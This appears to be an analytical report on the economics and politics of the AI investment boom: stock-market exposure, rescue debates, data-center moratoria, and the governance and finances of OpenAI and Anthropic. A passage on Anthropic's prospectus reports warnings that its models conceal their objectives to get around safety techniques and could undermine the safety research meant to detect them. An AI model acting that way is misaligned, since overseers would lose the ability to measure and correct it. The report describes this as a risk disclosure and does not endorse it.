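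Economists disagreed even more about 2025. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, later put AI investment's contribution for the whole year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*. Furman's figure doesn't account for imports, and Knightley points out that the category it covers includes photocopiers and medical instruments.

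Even the estimates that subtract imports may overstate how much a slowdown in AI spending would hurt the economy, because AI takes workers, chips and borrowed money from other industries. Investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, according to *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026). Some of that investment might recover if AI companies built less.

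AI spending supplied a third of economic growth in early 2026. If it merely stopped growing, the economy would lose that third, which would be a slowdown rather than a recession. Cuts to the spending would hurt more. The four largest spenders have budgets equal to a little over 2 percent of GDP. If they halved those budgets, and imports made up 60 percent of the spending they cut (a share assumed for illustration), GDP would fall by about 0.4 percent before any effect on jobs, lending or share prices.

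### Shares, pensions and jobs

The stock market depends on AI far more than GDP does. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) reports that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in October 2026. The 41 include eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, and the figure counts each company's whole value, including businesses such as Amazon's retail operations.

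Many voters own technology shares through their pension funds without having chosen them. A Bloomberg analysis of more than 70 pension funds found that about 44 percent of their stock investments, or $610 billion, was in technology companies, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026). A president who caused a crash would reduce the retirement savings even of people who have never used a chatbot.

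Falling share prices would also reduce household spending, though perhaps by less than politicians fear. Knightley assumes that households spend about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, because rich people own most of the shares and spend little of their gains. At that rate, a $3 trillion fall in share prices would cut spending by $45 billion, or about 0.15 percent of a year's output, even if American households owned all the shares.

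The number of jobs is small by comparison. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune. That is about 0.2 percent of American jobs, and most of these construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Financial authorities worry more about how losses would spread. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) called an AI correction a top risk to markets and warned about $1.4 trillion of circular deals. Losses could spread through the companies' financing of one another and through investors with holdings in many of them, according to the Chinese news report *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (金融界, 2026). The IMF is concerned that investment, borrowing and expected profits could outpace real productivity gains, according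 to *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (IANS, 2026). Such a warning could lead a government to restrain the boom early or to avoid disturbing it.

### OpenAI's talk of a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and a government "backstop" to help finance chips and data centers. Many people took this as a request for loan guarantees, according to Truthout's *With Big Tech Talking Government Backing*. With such a guarantee, the government repays the lender if the borrower cannot, so lenders accept lower interest. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of OpenAI's debt from 9 to 5 percent (invented figures), the company would save $4 billion a year, even if the government never had to pay.

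David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, quickly responded that there would be "no federal bailout", since the country had at least five major frontier developers and others would replace any that failed. Friar said on November 6 that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Altman wrote that OpenAI would not take a bailout, although it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories, which the government wanted.

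Sacks's refusal is only weak evidence that the government would let OpenAI fail, because refusing a rescue is easy while nobody needs one. OpenAI has also sought less conspicuous help. *OpenAI's Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that the company lobbied to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers, servers and power equipment. That credit would be worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of eligible spending.

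### Why it helps to seem too big to fail

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht thinks OpenAI gains more from the impression that the government would not let it collapse than from an actual rescue. Developers need help with permits, electricity and copyright, and a president who fears a crash will hesitate to withdraw that help. The impression also reassures investors and foreign governments that are deciding whether to do business with OpenAI. Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wanted a rescue, since a company that needed one might never win back investors and the public.

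Leicht finds three supports for this impression:

- AI drives the stock market, and a crash would damage any president, especially one who takes credit for rising prices.
- OpenAI has made deals with many companies and foreign governments, which would have their own reasons to ask Washington to save it.
- AI is valuable to the economy and to national security, and OpenAI has become so closely identified with AI that its failure could look like the industry's failure.

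He also gives three reasons why a rescue might not come. Governments rescue companies more for their political importance than for their market value. The carmakers that the US government saved in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, an important state in elections, and Lockheed, saved in 1971, was essential to the military. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California. It could claim strategic importance, but a crash would make people doubt that claim. This last argument has weakened since he wrote, because government agencies now use frontier models for security work, so the models' strategic value rests less on forecasts.

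Leicht also expects other companies to absorb much of what a failed developer left behind. They could hire its researchers and rent its data centers, and some of the planned spending is for things nobody has built yet. That would limit the damage to the economy, but lenders could still lose a lot if the chips sold cheaply.

His remaining reason is that AI is unpopular, so rescuing an AI company would also be unpopular. This point grew stronger in 2026, when voters in several states elected governors who had promised to look again at data centers.

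### Whether a failure would force a rescue

When asked whether OpenAI could ever merit a rescue, Furman, who worked on the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, said "definitely not" because AI companies are "not banks". He advises OpenAI part-time on labor issues, and his answer matched the company's public position. But he also said the government should put no money into AI companies at all, which goes against OpenAI's lobbying for tax credits.

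Furman's argument depends on a difference between OpenAI and a bank. A bank's depositors can all demand their money on the same day, but the bank has lent it out for years at a time, so fear alone can destroy a sound bank. OpenAI's shareholders cannot demand their money back. Furman also compares AI with the dot-com boom, which ended in a shallow recession, and adds that technology shares are a smaller part of household wealth than housing was before 2008.

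The comparison is less reassuring than when he made it in 2025, because AI companies now borrow much more. Technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by October 12, according to 凤凰网. They also accounted for a record 19.7 percent of new high-yield bonds, which are riskier.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* reports that Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks rivals would stop rushing to buy chips if OpenAI stumbled, and up to half of the capital spending that supports growth could halt. Chips also serve as collateral for loans. If a lender has lent $70 against chips worth $100, and their price falls to $50, a default costs the lender $20. Many such losses at once would make lenders cautious toward other borrowers.

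Singh and Furman disagree about the damage, but both doubt that the government would step in. This suggests that a company can be very important to the economy without being able to count on a government rescue.

Rescuing an AI developer might increase the government's leverage over it. In 2009 the Obama administration made General Motors replace its chief executive as a condition of further aid. A developer that needed public money to survive could hardly refuse outside testing of its models.

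### Threats to leave and promises to invest

In September 2025 the press reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked their restructuring, though OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The attorney general still secured his conditions, including advance notice of any move. Altman said afterwards that he had told the attorney general OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The possibility of a move may have made California more willing to settle, but it was not a strong threat, because OpenAI would have had to persuade its researchers to move and the state would have kept a claim to protect charitable assets already there.

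Britain had less leverage over OpenAI because the company had only promised to build. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a British data center project with Nvidia and the cloud company Nscale. In April 2026, according to press reports, it paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. British businesses pay some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, so OpenAI might have paused the project whatever the rules were. It lost nothing by also citing regulation, and doing so put pressure on ministers, who were then deciding whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission.

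Companies have often promised investments while governments were considering AI rules. The examples below come from press reports.

| Country | Investment promised | Rules under consideration | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About £31 billion from US technology companies, September 2025 | A law on the most powerful models | Had already delayed the bill |
| India | $15 billion from Google in October 2025, then $17.5 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon in December | National AI guidelines | Published guidelines in November without proposing a new AI law |
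| South Korea | At least $5 billion from Amazon, October 2025 | A general AI law passed in 2024 | Let the law take effect in January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines |

Britain delayed its bill before the investment promises, and two of India's three promises came after its guidelines, so the timing is weak evidence that these governments traded light rules for investment. They may have softened their rules in the hope of attracting money, which is how Lindblom thought structural power works, or they may have preferred light rules all along. South Korea got both the investment and the law. Britain also kept its tax on large digital companies, although the US government objected to it and suspended a technology agreement between the two countries in December 2025.

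### Why the European Union postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were supposed to start meeting them on August 2, 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

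The European Commission cited two genuine practical problems when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and many member countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, a bank could have spent a lot on checking its lending software and still not known whether it had done enough.

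The Commission faced political pressure too. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The Commission ruled out any pause in July but changed its mind within months. It is reasonable to infer that the pressure contributed, but the standards also fell further behind schedule during those months.

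The evidence is weaker that Europe delayed some of its AI rules because it depended on AI spending. The Commission did want investment, and in February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. But the delay mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, many of them European. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which bind OpenAI and Anthropic, began on schedule in August 2026. If the Commission had been trying to please the biggest investors, it would more likely have postponed enforcing those rules.

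### The places that refused data centers

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition in the United States. Its first report found that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by March 2025, but only $18 billion of that was blocked. Its next report counted $98 billion for roughly the following three months. Brookings notes that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. The dollar totals are a rough guide to the scale of opposition because a single large campus can add billions.

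Ohio has gone further than most states. It had 125 local moratoria, or temporary bans, on data centers before the November elections (Rogelberg 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). Another 21 local measures were on the ballot. Four towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them outright (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

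Whole states have been more hesitant. According to press reports, Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in a struggling town. This is a simple case of structural power, since a single investment was enough to stop the law.

Governors have shown the most power to limit data centers broadly, according to The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win*. Three Democrats elected governor in November had promised to reexamine data center expansion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*). Gina Hinojosa of Texas went furthest, campaigning for an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed protections for residents, including a requirement to hire union labor and a ban on secrecy agreements. About a quarter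 of the planned American AI buildout is in Texas, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

These refusals are evidence against the idea that governments depend too much on investment to turn it away. A data center brings construction work and tax revenue, but it burdens its neighbors and employs few people once it is running, so it offers voters much less than a car factory does. The companies can also build elsewhere. The industry's trade group insists that construction will continue, and Trump has promised to cooperate with any state that welcomes data centers, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

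### Why blocking a building may not constrain a model

A town that refuses a data center blocks construction on only one site. The AI developer can still rent computing power in another state or country, and its existing models keep running.

Training can also fit under local limits. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations needed 32,000 chips and about 40 megawatts for three months. An Ohio town with a 25-megawatt limit would reject that site. But half as many chips could finish the run in six months on 20 megawatts, or the developer could split the work between two sites with a fast connection. Larger runs are harder to divide, so a shortage of big sites might still delay the most ambitious models.

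A pause in many states at once would have more effect, mainly by slowing the growth of total computing capacity. Developers would then have to choose among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. They might protect training and raise prices, in which case the pause would affect customers before it affected researchers.

Blocking new data centers can help the largest companies. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, points out that slower permits in Texas would hurt smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave before the hyperscalers. Companies that already own data centers could charge more for capacity while others waited for permits.

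States could influence models by attaching conditions to permits, such as requiring any developer that trains models at a new site to admit safety inspectors. Hinojosa's published demands, however, concern workers, secrecy and residents, which states know how to regulate. If companies accept demands like hers, local governments will have shown real leverage over how the industry builds its sites but almost none over the models it trains there.

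### What a falling market would reveal

Investors gave politicians a brief warning on November 5, two days after the elections, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq 5.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a wipeout of shares tied to the data center buildout. Fear of moratoria was one cause, but so were high valuations and weak earnings at some chip companies.

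On November 11, Hinojosa still wanted to suspend construction, according to EconoTimes' *Texas Gov.-Elect Hinojosa Seeks Pause on New Data Center Construction* (2026). This is only weak evidence against Lindblom, because she had not yet taken office and voters could not blame her for the economy. Her decision in 2027, when she has a state budget to balance, will be more informative.

A longer fall in AI investment would be a proper test of whether governments hold back because they depend on the spending, but the result would vary with the cause. If regulation had frightened investors, companies could offer to resume building in return for looser rules, and officials would be tempted to accept. If customers had stopped paying for AI, loosening the rules would not bring the investment back, so officials would gain little from it. Researchers would need to record which restrictions were in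 force before the fall, then check which ones officials dropped and what reasons they gave.

A crash would also weaken the companies. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments it has promised, and it might struggle to raise money or keep its customers. It would then need government contracts or loan guarantees more than the government needed its spending. If officials provided that help without asking for anything on safety in return, that would be the clearest sign yet that they hold back because they depend on the industry.

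## Whether investors restrain the companies or push them on

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on private investors' money, so those investors can set conditions long before either company needs a public rescue. They could ask for more testing or for faster releases. But Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders, so their influence has to come from lawsuits, contracts or the threat to stop investing.

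### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which it describes in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
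| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders keep their 50.1 percent of the vote even if they give away almost all their other shares. If a majority of them cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the Class A vote, so public shareholders can decide a general vote only when the founders are divided. The Class F share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

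Investors often accept weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that listed after 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Weak voting rights may not have caused the good returns, but given this record, investors have little reason to demand more votes.

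Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive none of the company's profits. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence releases mainly through advice and their choice of directors.

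The trust has not always held a majority on the board. In early October one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Anthropic's shareholders can dissolve its trust only if all seven founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks founders and employees could unite to do this in a dispute over delaying a model, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Employees hold about $232 billion of Anthropic's equity, so a delay could cost them a lot.

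Anthropic's management decides on most releases. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make some of the danger unavoidable. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks how the company would settle a disagreement among them, and whether a safety decision could stand if the chief executive objected.

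### What the OpenAI Foundation can decide

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, regardless of the size of its stake. According to OpenAI, it owned about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring in October 2025, though later share sales have probably reduced that.

The OpenAI foundation's safety committee can stop any release, while Anthropic's trust has to approve the risk report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument about competitors' models. But OpenAI's managers and the company's own board, rather than the foundation, negotiate compute contracts, set prices and plan new models. By the time a finished model reaches the safety committee, OpenAI may have spent billions of dollars on it and promised it to customers.

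The foundation is also less separate from the company than Anthropic's trust is. In September 2026 every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. If those directors approved a dangerous plan for the company, they would have to dismiss themselves from the company's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees would be dismissing other people.

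### What directors owe, and who can sue them

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Delaware law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. They may delay a model at shareholders' expense, or release a risky one because they think its benefits justify the risk. A court will generally accept either decision if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter because it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they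 decide safety and security issues.

People harmed by an AI model cannot sue the directors for balancing these interests badly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the corporate form makes directors directly accountable only to shareholders. The company created the trust partly to fill this gap, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

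Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for its shareholders to sue. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the shares in an unlisted public benefit corporation, but once it is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At the closing price on the second day of trading, 2 percent of Anthropic's issued shares was worth about $23 billion, so the listing lowered the threshold more than ten-thousandfold. A small fund can now sue because it thinks Anthropic is neglecting safety or because it thinks the company is being too cautious, though the lenient legal test makes either case hard to win.

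Enforcing the trust agreement is much more expensive. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can do so only if they have held 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for at least a year and keep them throughout the case. A stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. Trustees, the founders' holding company and Anthropic itself can also enforce the agreement, but if they all chose to ignore a breach, few outsiders could do anything about it.

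### How a listing can restrain a developer

A listed company must tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. People who bought shares in an offering have a particularly strong claim, because they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose Anthropic had left a serious loss of control out of its prospectus, and its shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 when the news came out. It sold about 1.13 billion shares to the public, so buyers could have lost up to $26 billion. Securities cases usually settle for a small part of the loss, but even 5 percent would be $1.3 billion, compared with California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report a safety incident.

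In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle with shareholders over a similar failure. They had accused it of hiding a software flaw that exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. An appeals court had let the case continue partly because Alphabet told investors such problems might happen even though it already knew about the flaw. Anthropic warns investors about many things its models "could" do, so it has reason to update those warnings when one of those things happens.

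Securities law punishes companies for hiding dangers rather than for creating them, though. If Anthropic warns plainly that a model might cause a disaster and it then does, the warning helps the company defend itself against shareholder suits. The money from a successful suit goes to investors, not to the people the model harmed. Some investors might not qualify, because plaintiffs must show that their shares came from the offering. That may be difficult for people who bought on the exchange, since employees were selling shares there from the first day.

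Investors can also withhold money, as they did when OpenAI had to shrink its autumn funding round. They apparently objected to the round's price and OpenAI's slower growth, and there is no sign that they asked for more safety testing.

### What Anthropic's prospectus revealed

The listing forced Anthropic to publish documents that critics had wanted for years. On October 7, loops complained that the trust agreement was secret and that the trust had no duty to make public filings. Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus 19 days later, which is how outsiders learned about the 10 percent rule.

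A week later, Anthropic added a more urgent disclosure that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Regulators had no law requiring this warning, and securities lawyers may have done more to prompt it than any AI safety agency.

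Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may therefore become less able to measure how well their behavior matches its intentions. Its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports these warnings and Anthropic's view that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

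Anthropic had warned about catastrophic AI for years, so the general warnings in its filing were less new than the contracts. But it blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business.

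Public benefit corporations must also report to shareholders on their public purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers the company's progress toward five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress, whereas a false statement in the prospectus could cost it billions of dollars.

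### Whether Anthropic can afford to slow down

Anthropic orders compute years before it knows how much customers will pay for it. Amodei has said the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. Even so, its commitments are large compared with its revenue, which was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

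The term in the filing ends in 2045. The first two rows below spread the original $895.4 billion evenly. The others use the $900.9 billion total and the payment schedule from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| How the payments fall | Amount per year | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly until the end of 2045 | $47 billion | 68 percent |
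| Evenly over ten years | $90 billion | 132 percent |
| Actual schedule, year to September 2027 | $71 billion | 104 percent |
| Actual schedule, October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | 172 percent |
| Actual schedule, 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | 44 percent |

Spreading the commitments evenly over 19 years understates the cost of the years before 2031. If compute and infrastructure kept taking 55 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need to take in about $213 billion a year to pay $117 billion, three times its recent pace.

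Anthropic has a strong reason to keep growing, but it could still afford a short delay. The payments it owes suppliers in the first year come to about $17 billion over 90 days. After its share sales, it had about $264 billion in cash and available credit, so it could cover those payments even with no revenue. Delaying one new model would cost much less than losing all revenue, because customers would keep paying for existing models.

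Anthropic could survive several years without growth. Suppose its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and its costs other than compute were $20 billion a year (an assumed figure, a little above the pace in the first half of 2026). It would have about $16 billion left at the end of 2030, when its compute payments become much smaller. If its revenue instead fell by a quarter and stayed there, it would run out of money in the spring of 2030.

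These estimates leave out the cost of repaying loans and compute payments with no fixed amount, which would use up the money sooner, but Anthropic can get out of some of its contracts. The danger is therefore a long pause in which customers leave for competitors. A law that made every developer pause at once would reduce that danger.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Google and Amazon hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but their contracts give them other kinds of influence. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Google's purchase of shares at the listing may have used up part of that sum. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose both sales and investment.

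The chip supplier Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of rent for equipment. The interest rate is 9 percent, or 13 percent on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9 percent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The arrangement helps Anthropic through a slow period but increases the revenue Anthropic needs later.

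A slowdown at Anthropic would not hurt all its suppliers. Google would still receive the minimum payments for its cloud services, and its own models might win some of Anthropic's customers, but its stake in Anthropic would probably lose value. Nvidia, an investor in both developers, could gain from one developer's pause if a competitor bought more chips, but a pause by all developers would hurt it much more than a pause by one.

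Amazon's agreement caps its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent, which limits any formal control. Amazon still has leverage as a supplier because Anthropic would struggle to replace Amazon's computing capacity quickly. Amazon could in principle use that leverage to demand more safety testing, but the published terms link its investment to computing capacity instead.

### Evidence that financing changed safety decisions

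OpenAI's restructuring is the best evidence that investors changed a developer's conduct, because half of the funding round led by SoftBank reportedly depended on it. OpenAI met this condition, which concerned its corporate form rather than the safety of any model, but the change could have removed the nonprofit's control if Delaware and California had not intervened.

The link is weaker at Anthropic. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards ready, according to press reports. It raised $30 billion the same month. Investors may have welcomed the change, but that is an inference from the timing. Anthropic said it made the change because stopping alone would do little good while competitors continued.

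Two months later, Anthropic restricted its new Mythos model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws, according to press reports. The restriction did not deter investors, who put in $65 billion the following month. This is only modest evidence that they value caution, because the restriction also drew attention to how powerful the model was.

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models were safe, and that it would not bend to business pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making a more limited commitment, in which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.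 On his reading, Anthropic is telling investors that it needs the same progress that would trigger its extra safety rules.

Anthropic has not yet faced a shareholder proposal. Federal rules have long required investors to hold shares for at least a year before submitting one, so people who first bought at the listing would have to wait until November 2027. The founders could then defeat any proposal they opposed, but a losing vote can still embarrass managers. In 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI failed with about 37 percent of the vote.

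### What a refused or conditional financing would show

An investor may refuse to buy shares because of the price, the company's growth or its safety record. A refusal shows that investors restrain developers only if the investor cites safety and the developer changes something to get the money. For example, a fund might offer $10 billion but hold back half until outside testers had approved a new model. The fund would have restrained the developer if the developer postponed the release to finish the tests, but not if it found another investor who didn't require them.

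Google's revenue targets could provide evidence that investors push the companies on. That evidence would be direct if internal messages showed that Anthropic shortened its testing to make a release before a funding deadline. Outsiders cannot now compare release dates with funding deadlines, because Anthropic blacked out the targets. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask for the full contracts, and a court could order Anthropic to produce them in a shareholder suit.
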